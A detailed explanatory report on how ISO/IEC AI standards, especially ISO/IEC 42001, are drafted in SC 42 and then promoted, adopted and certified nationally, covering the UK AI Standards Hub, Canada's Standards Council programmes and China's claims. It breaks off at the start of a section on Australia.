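# National promotion and adoption of ISO/IEC AI standards: the UK AI Standards Hub, Canada, Australia and other countries

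## How an international AI standard becomes a national one

A technical standard is a document in which specialists set down agreed terms, requirements or methods, so that buyers, sellers and regulators can refer to the same ones. The main international source of AI standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), a committee run jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). SC 42 writes standards but cannot make anyone use them. National organisations choose the committee's experts, vote on its drafts, sell the finished standards under national numbers and decide which auditors are competent to check compliance with them.

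### Who belongs to SC 42

Countries take part in SC 42 through their national standards bodies; companies and individuals cannot join. ISO has 173 members, one per country, each the organisation most representative of standardisation there. BSI is the member for the UK and Standards Australia is the member for Australia. Many members are part of government or have a mandate from it, as ISO acknowledges, while others are private. The Standards Council of Canada is a federal Crown corporation that reports to Parliament through a minister. Even so, the standards body holds the seat, not a ministry.

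SC 42 first met in Beijing in April 2018, and the American standards body, ANSI, provides its secretariat. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), by September 2025 the committee had 49 participating members, 26 observing members and more than 800 experts, with 40 published documents and 61 projects under way. The Directives, the common rulebook of ISO and IEC (ISO/IEC, 2026), require participating members to vote on every question formally put to the committee. A member that fails to vote gets a reminder, and becomes an observer if it doesn't give a satisfactory answer within four weeks. Observers may read documents, comment and attend meetings.

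Some outside organisations also take part as "liaisons", which can see documents and send people to meetings. ISO lists the OECD, the European Commission and the Partnership on AI among SC 42's liaisons. Liaisons of this grade may also propose a new standard, but they cannot vote.

Companies still take part through employees whom national bodies send as experts. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025) points out that most participation in standards work comes from large multinationals, which can afford to keep skilled teams for it. Small firms, charities and academics struggle to keep up. A country that wants a different mix of participants has to take steps at home to change it.

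### From many comments to one vote

A new standard begins as a proposal, which two-thirds of the participating members that vote must approve. In a committee as large as SC 42, at least five of them must also nominate experts. Those experts draft the text in a working group and, according to ISO, act independently rather than as delegates of their countries.

National bodies give their positions at the next step, when the draft goes to the whole committee for comment, by default for eight weeks. Once the committee's chair judges there is consensus, the text goes to every national body for a twelve-week vote. At this "enquiry" stage even a country that never joined SC 42 may vote. The draft passes if two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. The count excludes abstentions and negative votes submitted without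 technical comments.

The second threshold can block a draft that meets the first. If all 49 participating members vote and nobody else does, the two-thirds rule allows sixteen objections, but thirteen already exceed a quarter and the draft fails. A draft that passes goes straight to publication unless it needs technical changes, in which case a final draft normally goes out for another vote under the same thresholds.

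Each country has one vote, however many experts it sends. Those experts may disagree, so a mirror committee, a national committee that follows an international one, decides the country's position. The UK's mirror committee for SC 42 is ART/1, which had 118 experts according to slides by BSI (2023). ART/1 also follows JTC 21, the European committee on AI standards, and can develop the UK's own documents.

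The Standards Council of Canada's *SCC Directives Part 3* (2023) sets out Canada's procedure in unusual detail. The Council posts each international ballot online and sets its own deadline two weeks before the international one. Committee members post comments and say how they think Canada should vote. The chair collates these, decides how to handle each comment and drafts a national position. The committee can approve the position by consensus, by the absence of sustained opposition, or by a formal vote in which more than half the members take part and two-thirds of the votes cast are positive. The Council then reviews the position and submits it.

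Two Canadian rules affect whose view becomes the national position. Members from the same organisation share a single vote, which stops a large company from dominating the vote by filling the committee with its staff. But a member who does not respond counts as not having objected. Members are unpaid volunteers, and although the Council wants a mix of industry, government, consumers, unions and researchers, a committee needs only eight people. When few members respond to a ballot, "Canada's position" may therefore be the opinion of those few. A committee that cannot agree is supposed to consider abstaining.

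### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

Countries have promoted ISO/IEC 42001 more than any other SC 42 standard. SC 42 approved the project plan in October 2020, and ISO and IEC published the standard in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, which consists of the policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews by which an organisation governs the AI it builds or uses. It follows the model of two older standards, ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security, and shares their structure so that a company can run all three together.

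The requirements in clauses 4 to 10 follow the plan-do-check-act management cycle. Clauses 4 to 6 roughly cover planning, in which the organisation works out its context and who has a stake in its AI, makes its leaders responsible for an AI policy, and sets objectives after assessing risks. Clauses 7 and 8 cover carrying out the plan, from staff competence and documentation to day-to-day operation. Clause 9 covers checking through monitoring, internal audit and management review. Under clause 10, the organisation corrects what went wrong, and the cycle starts again.

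Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 adds 38 controls under nine objectives, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026). A control is a specific measure, such as keeping event logs or giving staff a way to report concerns. Judging by the guidance headings in Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024), nine of the controls concern the life cycle of an AI system and five concern data, including its origin.

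Two assessments are particularly important. The organisation uses the AI risk assessment to identify what could go wrong and decide what to do about it. The AI system impact assessment covers how the system could affect individuals, groups and society. SC 42 has since published a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42005, on how to carry out an impact assessment.

ISO/IEC 42001 does not contain a test of whether a model is safe. One control deals with verification and validation, so an organisation needs a method for testing its systems, but it chooses the tests and the pass mark. The standard governs an organisation's processes, as Dhiman stresses, and which risks are unacceptable depends on context, contract or law. A well-run company could satisfy every clause and still release a model that does harm. Checking AI systems themselves would take a different kind of scheme. SC 42 has drafted guidance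 for designing one, which BSI opened to public comment on its *BS ISO/IEC 42007* page.

### Three things people call adoption

When someone reports that a country has "adopted" ISO/IEC 42001, it pays to ask who did what. The word covers three separate acts.

A national standards body may adopt the standard by publishing its text. Standards Australia did so on 16 February 2024 as an identical adoption, which means that the document gains a national number and preface but its technical content is unchanged. This put the document on sale but did not require any Australian organisation to use it. Publication is also not good evidence of national enthusiasm, because it is close to routine. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade gives international standards a special status, and *ISO and IEC recommended practices for standardization by national bodies* (2023) covers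 using them as the basis for national ones. Even ISO's "correspondent" members, which cannot vote on the drafts, may adopt the resulting standards.

Alternatively, an organisation may have decided to follow the standard. It can use the international edition whether or not its own country has published a national one, and it can do so without seeking certification.

A law or policy may also refer to the standard. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 recognised ISO/IEC 42001, alongside a voluntary framework from the US standards agency NIST, as a basis for a legal defence. This gave companies a reason to follow the standard without requiring them to. Colorado repealed and replaced the act in 2026, but this did not change the text of the standard or invalidate anyone's certificate.

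Under the EU AI Act, a provider that follows a "harmonised" standard gains a presumption of conformity, which means regulators start by assuming that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European standards organisations produce harmonised standards at the European Commission's request. JTC 21 can adopt SC 42 texts, as Lewis and colleagues note, but an ISO/IEC standard does not confer the presumption on its own. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would still have to show that each high-risk system meets the Act.

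### Certifiers and the bodies that check them

ISO writes standards but does not certify organisations against them (Standards Norway, 2024). Separate firms audit organisations and issue certificates to those they judge to meet the standard. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year.

This raises an obvious problem, since the organisation that wants the certificate also pays the certifier. Accreditation is the answer to it. An accreditor, in many countries a single national body, examines the certifier and confirms that it is competent and impartial. So an accreditor accredits a certifier, and a certifier certifies a company. A company that calls itself "accredited to ISO/IEC 42001" has almost certainly muddled the two. (Canada's committee rules use "accreditation" in yet another sense, for permission to attend an international meeting.)

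According to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*, ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to certifiers who audit management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for those who audit AI management systems. ISO/IEC 42006 was not published until the year to September 2025, so anyone who certified companies against ISO/IEC 42001 in the first months after ISO/IEC 42001 came out did so without the additional requirements.

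No one has to take part at any stage of this process. ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary, and it becomes binding on a company only if a law requires it, a contract includes it or a buyer refuses to deal without it. In practice, a large customer can have more influence than a law on whether a company adopts the standard.

### One company's route

The UK AI Standards Hub exists partly to tell businesses and other interested people about draft standards. *How a standard in development (ISO/IEC 42001) can meet collective AI Governance*, a post on the Hub's website by McGarr, a BSI employee, announced that the draft was open for public comment until 10 January 2023. Informing participants is the least expensive thing a country can do, and without it a small firm that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, might hear of the standard only after the vote. When a reader turned up after the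 deadline, McGarr replied that there were still a couple of days to send something in.

The firm's comment, that small suppliers need an impact assessment they can afford to carry out, goes to ART/1, which considers it with the other comments before the UK votes. But the firm can comment only on existing drafts. National bodies chose the subject years earlier, when they backed a management system standard and offered experts to work on it. At that stage, a country can set priorities by deciding which projects to propose and where to send its experts, as Canada has tried to do with a national roadmap. A country can also seek leadership posts. In November 2024 a Canadian, Paul Cotton, was convenor of the working group responsible for ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024).

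In 2024 the firm buys the British edition, BS ISO/IEC 42001:2023. The national body decides whether and when to publish the text, and on what terms to sell it. The price matters more to a firm of forty people than to one of forty thousand, but standards bodies get part of their income from these sales. In 2023 SC 42 agreed to ask for its basic terminology standard, ISO/IEC 22989, to be free. A firm starting today would need to check which edition is current, because BSI's *ART/1* page lists BS ISO/IEC 42001:2023 as withdrawn since 25 March 2026.

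The firm then spends some months writing an AI policy, giving named people responsibility for it, and assessing how its rankings could affect applicants. It could stop there, but a bank that wants the software asks for a certificate, so the firm hires a certifier. The certifier's auditor reads the records, interviews staff and looks for signs that the firm acted on its own impact assessment. The auditor does not test the software on a thousand applications to find out whether it treats women fairly.

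A careful bank will check who accredited the certifier. Accrediting certifiers for this specific standard is a country's last opportunity to intervene. Where no national accreditor offers this, a firm must find a certifier accredited abroad or show its customers an unaccredited certificate.

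## How the UK AI Standards Hub informs and recruits participants

The Hub came out of the National AI Strategy, a ten-year plan that the UK government published in September 2021. In January 2022 ministers announced a pilot and chose the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, to lead it, with support from BSI and NPL. In *New UK initiative to shape global standards for Artificial Intelligence*, the government said it hoped that more British organisations would help to write AI standards and that the UK would, in the words of the digital minister Chris Philp, "lead the world in developing AI standards".

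The UK has one vote on SC 42's drafts however many people take part, so new recruits increase its influence only if they improve the comments it submits or volunteer as the experts who draft the text.

The Hub was announced in January 2022 and launched on 12 October that year before an audience of 1,024, of whom 916 were online. Its six-month pilot began with the launch and ended in March 2023. Computer Weekly's *Turing launches government-backed AI standards information hub* (2022) incorrectly reports that the government had already trialled the Hub in January. During the pilot, responsibility for the Hub within government passed from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) to the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

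Most of what outsiders know about the pilot comes from *AI Standards Hub Evaluation 2023* (Taylor, Caeiro and Pagnacco, 2023), which DSIT commissioned from Oxford Information Labs, a consultancy specialising in internet governance. According to the evaluation, the Turing coordinated the partners, dealt with the department and contributed its research on how AI affects society. BSI contributed expertise in writing standards, and NPL, the laboratory that maintains the country's primary measurement standards, contributed expertise in measurement, including in judging how much confidence a test result deserves.

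BSI also has a commercial interest in the outcome, since it sells standards and certification. At the launch, its director-general of standards, Scott Steedman, promised that BSI would champion ISO/IEC 42001 as a British Standard. BSI's commercial interest helps to explain why the partners valued the government's backing, which they credited with helping others see the Hub as commercially neutral.

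### What a user can do there

The AI Standards Hub divides its work into four "pillars": an observatory, community and collaboration, knowledge and training, and research and analysis. The observatory is a set of searchable libraries on the Hub's website. The main one is a database of published and draft standards from various bodies. Users can filter the entries, see what stage a draft has reached and ask to be notified when it reaches the next one. Separate libraries cover government policies and research. By the end of the pilot, the database held 346 standards, including some that support AI without being specifically about it, and users had run more than 6,000 searches.

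The community pillar consists of workshops, webinars and online discussions, where users can ask committee members questions. Respondents to the evaluation's survey ranked it the most important of the four pillars. It also included a forum for regulators, who had told the partners that they lacked the time to influence standards and did not understand them well enough. Over three sessions, participation in the forum grew from 21 people to 71, across 25 regulatory bodies. Regulators are useful recruits because a company has more reason to follow a standard if its regulator refers to it.

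Training is probably the place to start for someone who has never seen a standard. The Hub had seven online modules by the end of the pilot, and it also ran live sessions, including one on measuring uncertainty in AI systems. The training covers how committees work, how to contribute to them, and the good practice that standards are supposed to capture. Survey respondents from private companies said this interested them most.

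The research pillar produces surveys of existing standards, gap analyses and policy recommendations. A user could consult these to check whether anyone is working on a problem before proposing a new standard for it. The Hub published two research reports and 16 blog posts during the pilot.

### From a database entry to a comment

Suppose a small firm sells software for ranking job applicants and wants to know what it will have to explain to them. It searches the Hub's database for standards on transparency, finds an international one still in draft and asks for updates. When the draft opens for public comment, the firm follows a link from the database entry to BSI's website, where it can read the text and object to a clause. The objection goes to ART/1, the UK's mirror committee.

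The Hub also tried to prompt people who would not have searched on their own. During the pilot, it notified users of ten changes in the status of standards and encouraged them to comment on four open drafts. It also held a workshop to gather views on transparency and explainability for standards that ISO and IEC were developing. BSI used such events to bring newcomers' comments to ART/1. The Hub has continued to hold them, and the AI Standards Hub's *Events* page lists a past consultation on a draft about securing AI from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body.

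Taylor and colleagues counted 793 clicks from the database to the BSI site that hosts the drafts. They do not report how many comments followed, how many of those ART/1 accepted, or how many changed an international text. Some visitors must have dropped out at each step, and one person may account for several clicks. To show that the Hub increased participation, BSI would need to compare the number and origin of comments on similar drafts before and after October 2022.

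### How far to trust the 2023 evaluation

Taylor and colleagues counted 869 user accounts and 15,100 website visitors for the Hub, and 801 people who attended its 13 events live. They concluded that the partners had delivered an "extremely successful" pilot, but these counts suggest only that the Hub quickly attracted a respectable audience.

The evidence about the effect on those people is much weaker. DSIT received 29 replies to its survey, equivalent to 3.34% of the accounts, and interviewed 16 participants. DSIT had therefore paid for the Hub, gathered participants' views of it and commissioned the evaluation. Oxford Information Labs added a questionnaire, but sent it only to DSIT and the three partners. The evaluators also decided in advance to count any step towards the Hub's goals as positive. This is understandable for a six-month-old project, but it made an unfavourable verdict unlikely.

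In one of the main survey results, 17 of the 25 people who answered (68%) agreed that the Hub was helping the UK's AI community to influence standards and take part effectively in developing them. Even if those 25 had been a random sample of users, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 48% to 83%. The sample was not random, because the evaluators warn that people who had lost interest in the Hub were less likely to reply.

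The evaluators also defined "promoter" generously. Respondents chose a number from 1 to 10, and anyone who chose 6 or more counted as a promoter. The term comes from the Net Promoter Score, a customer survey method in which only a 9 or a 10 qualifies. So the 17 may include people who were only slightly positive.

The evaluation also reports that 82.4% of respondents considered the Hub a good place to collaborate, but it doesn't give the number who answered. If there were 29 replies or fewer, only 14 out of 17 would produce that percentage. The evaluation also gives two different results, 67% and 56%, for identically worded statements that the Hub was giving the UK an internationally recognised voice. The questionnaire contained three similar statements, about standards development, market behaviour and policy, so one of the results is probably mislabelled, and it is safer not to rely on either.

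The interviews are more useful for learning what people liked about the Hub than for measuring its effect. Interviewees praised the database and described the Hub as a trusted "one-stop-shop", but most said they could not judge its effect on the adoption of standards because it was so new. They also knew less than the partners about the Hub's international work, on which the partners had reported good progress. The partners themselves wanted a better test of the Hub's success. One suggestion was to measure the percentage increase in UK participation in standards development, which would have reflected the Hub's purpose much more closely than the number of accounts.

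### Barriers for small firms and charities

The interviewees were clearer about why people stay away from standards work. They called the system "impenetrable" to outsiders, "disorganised" and "excessively political". One, from a civil society organisation, complained that standards bodies give newcomers no introduction and leave them to face "very boring documents" on their own. Interviewees also said that in many industries nobody comes across AI standards in their ordinary work.

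The Hub is well suited to fixing this. Its searchable database reduces the time people spend looking for standards, its training explains the procedure, and its workshops let people raise concerns without first mastering a committee's rules. Interviewees said the training had helped people do more than attend and vote.

Lack of time is harder to remedy, because a charity with four staff may fully understand the process and still be unable to spare anyone to follow a draft for three years. By the end of the pilot, the partners reported limited involvement from civil society, more interest around London than elsewhere, and difficulty turning discussions into collaborations.

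Several of the remedies they proposed extended existing work, such as content for particular audiences and more training for civil society. Others would have committed money or people to participation through events in other cities, paid travel, funding for community projects, and a fellowship programme for people joining standards development. These would do more to change who sits on the committees, but they would also cost more, because every extra fellow needs a stipend, while a web page costs about the same however many people read it.

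### Who should pay

DSIT gave the pilot about £1.3 million in seed funding, and the partners contributed staff and other resources in kind. Both sides agreed that the Hub needed a long-term plan, but the partners wanted DSIT to keep contributing money, while DSIT wanted them to take full ownership and find a range of funders. It thought this would make the Hub more legitimate and save public money.

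Both positions have some merit. A project that depends on one department is vulnerable if the minister changes or the department disappears, as this one did. But the small firms and charities that the Hub most wants to reach are the least able to pay for it. Large technology companies could easily pay, but they already take part in standards work, and relying on their sponsorship would make it harder for the Hub to appear neutral. Taylor and colleagues warned that charging users might force the Hub to change its strategy to suit those users.

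The evaluators recommended that the partners spend the next six months planning for the following two to three years and look for income outside government. They suggested that DSIT either prepare an orderly exit or become a formal partner and pay part of the cost. The partners said that a six-month funding horizon had already limited their ability to set long-term goals.

### From online platform to international summits

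The Hub continued after its pilot ended, and its most visible activity since then has been an annual conference. It held its first Global Summit in London on 17 and 18 March 2025, co-organised with the OECD, the UN human rights office and the Partnership on AI. Speakers came from ISO, IEC and the European Commission, and from institutions in countries including Kenya, South Korea, Japan and China. The second day focused on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as chatbots, and on connecting AI safety researchers with the people who write standards.

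The second summit, in Glasgow on 16 and 17 March 2026, had a more practical theme. According to the AI Standards Hub, it covered how standards, measurement and assurance (testing and auditing that gives others grounds to trust a system) can build confidence in AI. DSIT held its own event in the same city on the second afternoon, covering other technologies such as quantum computing and semiconductors, according to the Hub's *UK Digital Standards Summit* page.

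These meetings gave the Hub the international profile that its participants had barely noticed in 2023. They are less obviously a way to recruit the firm with the hiring software. People could attend the Glasgow meeting in person only by invitation, although anyone could watch online. The line-up of senior officials shows that the Hub can bring important people together, but not whether the meetings changed any standard.

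### Who runs the Hub now

The partnership has changed since the launch. The Hub's "About" page now includes a profile of UKAS, the national accreditation body, alongside those of the three founders, and a UKAS representative helped welcome guests to Glasgow on behalf of the Hub's partners. The page still defines the Hub as a partnership of the Turing, BSI and NPL, so UKAS's exact status is unclear.

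The Turing has been moving towards other work. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, urged it to put defence and national security first, and in 2026 UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research, reviewed the institute. Florian Ostmann, who had led the Turing's work on the Hub, was at the London School of Economics by the time of the Glasgow summit. But the Turing was still involved in the Hub. One of its policy fellows took part in the partners' welcome, and one of its research managers had duties that included supporting the Hub's development.

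The Turing led the pilot, but the "About" page does not list a lead partner, so it is hard to tell who is in charge. The page also omits the budget and the current size of the database. The evaluation's figure of 346 standards dates from March 2023, before ISO/IEC 42001 was published, so it does not show how complete or up to date the database is today. It is safer to check an entry's status with the body that publishes the standard before relying on it.

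In July 2026 the government announced that it would break up DSIT, the sponsoring department, and divide its functions among other departments. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), AI strategy and the AI Security Institute went to the Cabinet Office, science went to a renamed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (DBIST), and telecoms and the Government Digital Service went to an enlarged DCMS. The announcement does not mention AI standards, NPL or the Hub.

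There is a case for each of the three departments inheriting the Hub. The Institute for Government, a think tank, places responsibility for AI in the Cabinet Office and the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* puts AI regulation within DBIST's remit, while BCS's *All change in government departments for the tech sector* reports that the AI minister works across the Cabinet Office and DBIST. DSIT had combined digital standards with trade and internet governance under one deputy director, which could point to DBIST or DCMS. Senior ministers from all three departments wrote to Parliament's Science and Technology Committee about the changes on 8 September 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Machinery of government changes* (2026). The July announcement did not settle which department would inherit the Hub, or whether any would pay for it.

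### NPL's Centre for AI Measurement

One of the partners, NPL, does have long-term public money, but for a different purpose. In January 2026 the government announced that NPL would lead a new Centre for AI Measurement, part of the AI Assurance Innovation Fund. *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement* (Horton, 2026) reports that the centre is meant to speed up the development of practical tools for identifying and reducing AI risks. The contract notice on Find a Tender (2026), the government's procurement site, lists research on evaluating AI, "with a focus on highly capable AI systems", and help for companies that develop assurance products.

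The contract is worth £10.5 million before VAT and runs from April 2026 to March 2030. NPL received it as a direct award, without a competition. It averages about £2.6 million a year. The Hub would have spent at a similar rate during its six-month pilot if all of its £1.3 million went on the pilot. The larger difference is the contract's length, which lets NPL plan four years ahead.

A standards committee can require a company to test its AI system, but someone has to work out which tests are meaningful. The Centre works on this problem, which wider participation in committees cannot solve by itself. In *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*, Crick (2026) points out that a test may show how a system performed on one dataset, but a buyer also needs to know the test conditions, how uncertain the result is and whether it applies to the buyer's own use. The hiring software might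 rank one employer's applicants fairly but not another's, because the data differ or because nobody at the second employer checks the rankings.

In September 2026, NPL asked for evidence, due by 9 October, to help decide which testing problems the Centre should take on first. The Centre's work could eventually supply methods for future standards. It could also be useful sooner, because companies can adopt a good test without waiting for SC 42 to vote on it.

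## How the Standards Council of Canada sets priorities for AI and data standards

The UK created its Hub to bring more people into standards work. Canada began by asking which data and AI standards it needed, and opened its own online hub only in 2025.

The Standards Council of Canada organised that exercise. It represents Canada in ISO and the IEC, recruits experts for their committees, and accredits both the organisations that write Canadian standards and the certifiers that check compliance, according to its *A future-ready Canada through standardization* (2025). Sixteen accredited organisations from Canada and the United States draft the standards and submit them to the Council for approval as National Standards of Canada. In the UK, by contrast, BSI both writes British Standards and sells certification, while UKAS handles accreditation.

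The Standards Council of Canada can declare a subject a priority, but it then has to find another organization to write the standard. The Digital Governance Standards Institute, for example, developed CAN/CIOSC 101, a national standard on the ethical design and use of automated decision systems.

### Thirty-five issues, thirty-five recommendations

In May 2019 the federal government launched its Digital Charter, a set of ten principles for digital and data policy, and named standards as one way to put them into practice. That summer the Council set up the Data Governance Standardization Collaborative, which welcomed newcomers to standards work. More than 220 people joined from government, industry, civil society, universities and standards organisations. Anil Arora, Canada's chief statistician, co-chaired it with Philip Dawson of the Responsible AI Institute, which develops certification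 schemes for AI.

The Council borrowed its method from ANSI, its American counterpart. By January 2020 the Collaborative had narrowed its subject to 35 issues and divided them among four working groups, which covered the foundations of data governance, data collection, access and sharing, and analytics, including AI. Members then used more than 500 keywords to search for existing standards. They found about 25,000 results, or roughly 12,000 after removing duplicates. They sorted these by relevance, asked standards organisations to check the lists and add drafts in progress, and looked for gaps. A gap meant that no published standard, specification or similar document covered the issue. High-priority gaps needed attention within two years, medium-priority gaps within two to five, and low-priority gaps later.

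The Standards Council of Canada published the results in 2021 as the *Canadian Data Governance Standardization Roadmap*, which makes one recommendation for each issue. On explainability, for example, the working group wanted people to be able to find out why an AI system had made a decision. Its search found many documents, but none dealt directly with the issue, mostly because they used the same words in a different sense. The group therefore recommended a standard way to explain an AI system's capabilities and results in human terms, and gave this medium priority. It left open who should write the standard, suggesting only a "national, regional or international" standards organisation.

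The Collaborative also tried out its list on health data, digital banking and food supply chains, and discussed these cases with more than 160 people at nine sessions. In the health case's example from the pandemic, Canada could deliver protective equipment to health regions but could not specify exactly which type they needed, because the regions did not use the same codes for it.

Not all of the roadmap's 35 recommendations point to a missing standard. The Collaborative chose the 35 issues before it looked for gaps, and it made a recommendation on every issue, whether or not it found a gap. On accountability, members found no definite gap but still recommended national best practices. On privacy, they recommended harmonising legislation across Canada, which standards bodies have no power to do.

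The agreement was also narrower than the membership suggests. The Council hired a consultancy, Firelight, to gather Indigenous views, but only 36 people completed its survey and 12 gave interviews, with few from Inuit and Métis organisations. The survey covered the ten foundational issues but not the six on analytics and AI.

### Recommendation 35 and ISO/IEC 42001

The last of the 35 issues was whether organisations have the right processes to check the quality of their AI and to respond when something goes wrong. The search found general management standards and some for traditional industries, but nothing specific to AI. Members knew that ISO and IEC were preparing ISO/IEC 42001. They recommended standardising how organisations govern AI and encouraging a wider range of people to help develop such standards. They gave the work medium priority. ISO and IEC published the standard a little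 over two years later.

Canadian experts in SC 42 had proposed the standard in 2020, according to the Standards Council of Canada's *AI accreditation pilot lessons learned report* (2024). The Collaborative was therefore endorsing a project that Canada had already helped to start, so the standard is not clearly a success for the roadmap.

The Council widened participation slightly when it arranged a trial of the draft ISO/IEC 42001. Participants had to join Canada's mirror committee for SC 42 to read the draft, which gave a financial institution, an accounting firm and the RAI Institute a route for their comments. They reported, for instance, that people disagreed about what "organization" and "bias" meant. The mirror committee passed this on, but SC 42 did not incorporate it into the standard.

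### The 2023 white paper

In 2023 the Council extended the Collaborative's remit to AI and renamed it the AI and Data Governance Standardization Collaborative. According to AI Governance Tracker's *Standards Council of Canada's AI Program (AI and Data Governance Standardization)*, Arora now chaired it with Dawson and Ashley Casovan, a former executive director of the RAI Institute.

To prepare for the wider remit, the Council had obtained a white paper, *Discerning signal from noise* (2023), from the Schwartz Reisman Institute at the University of Toronto. The paper drew on interviews, academic articles and legal documents. It described the United States, China and the European Union as having markets large enough to shape AI standards but diverging approaches to regulation. For example, the EU was planning detailed legal requirements, while the US and UK preferred broad principles. A country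 with a smaller market, such as Canada, had to consider what its companies would need in order to sell abroad.

All three large powers intended to use audits, certification or similar checks, which the researchers saw as one source of cohesion. This doesn't mean they agree on what to check, because two countries can both require an audit and still accept different standards.

Accreditors can reduce duplication by recognising each other's work, but in 2025 the Standards Council of Canada reported that Europe was moving away from mutual recognition and that protectionism was growing in standards for fields such as AI.

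The white paper recommended closer cooperation with standards bodies in the US and EU, and more Canadian participation in international committees, especially by small firms and Indigenous peoples. It also proposed that academics and companies work together and bring their results to committees without having to join them. This could suit a researcher who has a useful way of measuring bias but doesn't have time for several years of meetings.

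The researchers also set out criteria for choosing priority use cases, the AI applications that standards work should focus on, and suggested examples. In 2021 the Collaborative had used its health, banking and food cases to illustrate a general list. Starting from an application would probably lead to narrower standards with requirements that are easier to test.

### Trying out the standard on a financial institution

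The Standards Council of Canada began preparing to accredit AI certifiers in October 2020. The Council's *Using Conformity Assessment to Test AI* describes an $80,000 project that was part of a three-phase plan. The main trial followed in 2023, according to the RAI Institute, which took part in it.

ATB Financial, an Alberta institution, volunteered to be assessed. It first completed the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a federal tool that scores an AI system on its intended use, its risks and the steps taken to reduce them. The accounting firm EY, acting as certifier, then turned the draft of ISO/IEC 42001 into specific controls and compared ATB's practices with them. ATB repeated the Algorithmic Impact Assessment after EY's review, and its score for reducing risk went up.

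The Standards Council of Canada concluded that certification might help organisations identify and reduce AI risks. The trial is weak evidence for this because it involved only one organisation, had no comparison group, and the Council reported no scores. EY also advised ATB on how to improve, whereas a certifier would normally only assess it, so the gain may have come from the advice. ATB did make AI impact assessments mandatory.

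In the trial, ATB and EY found it hardest to tell whether they had identified all of ATB's AI. Staff may build models outside the usual technical teams, suppliers may provide others, and ordinary business software may have AI built in. An auditor cannot judge how well a company manages a system that nobody has listed. Participants were also sometimes unsure which evidence the draft required and which was optional. EY's involvement raised another problem, because accountants' professional rules may make it hard for them to act as ISO certifiers.

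Separately, the RAI Institute used its own scheme to assess an ATB AI system that made recommendations to customers. As a result, the institute removed or changed about five of the scheme's roughly 100 questions.

Participants' comments led to discussions about national and international guidance. The Standards Council of Canada's *Growth and prosperity through standardization* (2025) reports that two Canadian-led international projects were approved in 2024–25. One will explain what ISO/IEC 42001 requires and why, and the other will give practical advice on implementing it. The trial may well have contributed to these projects. If it did, it is better evidence of Canadian influence than the roadmap's endorsement of a standard already in progress.

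### The first accredited certifier

The Council launched its accreditation programme for ISO/IEC 42001 in early 2025. In September it announced that MHM Advisory was the first certifier to qualify. Sartoretto (2025), in *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness*, reports that the Council used a draft of ISO/IEC 42006, which sets additional requirements for AI certifiers, to avoid waiting for the final text. MHM then had to move to the published version, against which the Council assesses all new applicants. Other certifiers had applied by then.

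Sartoretto, who works for the Council, also reports that ISO/IEC 42001 is deliberately general, which limits what these certificates can show. In riskier settings, the Council thinks certifiers should combine the standard with a scheme for the sector that adds criteria an auditor can test and rules on how much to sample, as food safety programmes do.

The Council has a financial interest in demand for accreditation, which brought in $11.4 million of the $15.9 million it received in 2024–25 from sources other than its federal appropriation. This income helps support a public body, but it is a reason to look for evidence from outside the Council that certification works.

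### Funding and targets

The 2021 federal budget gave the Council $8.6 million over five years for AI standards. This was about 2% of the funding listed in the *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* by ISED, Canada's industry department. Because the Council is a Crown corporation, the evaluation left out the standards work and so cannot show what the money achieved.

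To track progress, the Collaborative promised action plans for all 35 recommendations within two years, and a dashboard, with support from Statistics Canada, to show which gaps had closed. The Standards Council of Canada instead reported on "standardization strategies" in 2024–25. It aimed to initiate 14 that year, bringing the total to 21 out of 65, and reported that it had met the target. A strategy counts as initiated once it has a defined scope and an agreed work plan, so the Council can meet its target before anyone has written a standard. The 65 strategies also don't correspond to the 35 recommendations, so one count can't be converted into the other.

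Much of the Council's other recent work helps people use existing standards. In May 2025, the Council and Statistics Canada opened the AI and Data Governance Standardization Hub, which offers guidance and training much as the UK's Hub does. The Council also planned a toolbox for 2026 to help small firms follow the government's voluntary code of conduct on AI.

In its new national AI strategy of June 2026, the government promised to renew funding for the Council's AI programme. CPA Ontario, the province's professional body for accountants, notes that the money is meant to support testing, certification and access to foreign markets. The commitment quoted by AI Governance Tracker does not include an amount.

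### China's count of 78 standards

China's market regulator is more directly involved in developing standards. In November 2026, Sun Wei, an official at the State Administration for Market Regulation, said that China had led the development of 78 international AI standards, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). The regulator worked with companies and research institutes on 29 foundational standards, in areas such as data governance and security. It also coordinated 15 technical bodies that developed 49 standards for particular sectors, including smart cities and manufacturing.

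The figure comes from the regulator itself, and Xinhua, the state news agency, neither defines "led" nor names the international organisations included. A country might claim to have led a standard because it proposed the project, supplied the editor or chaired the working group. SC 42 had published only 40 documents by September 2025, so the 78 probably include work from other committees or organisations, unfinished drafts, or both. Canada's claim to have led ISO/IEC 42001 is easier to check because it concerns one named standard.

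## How Australia and other countries adopt and certify ISO/IEC 42001

Canada can claim some credit for proposing ISO/IEC 42001. Most other countries only had to decide what to do with the finished text. Standards Australia announced an Australian edition, AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023, just sixty days after ISO and the IEC published the standard on 18 December 2023.

### What changed in Australia

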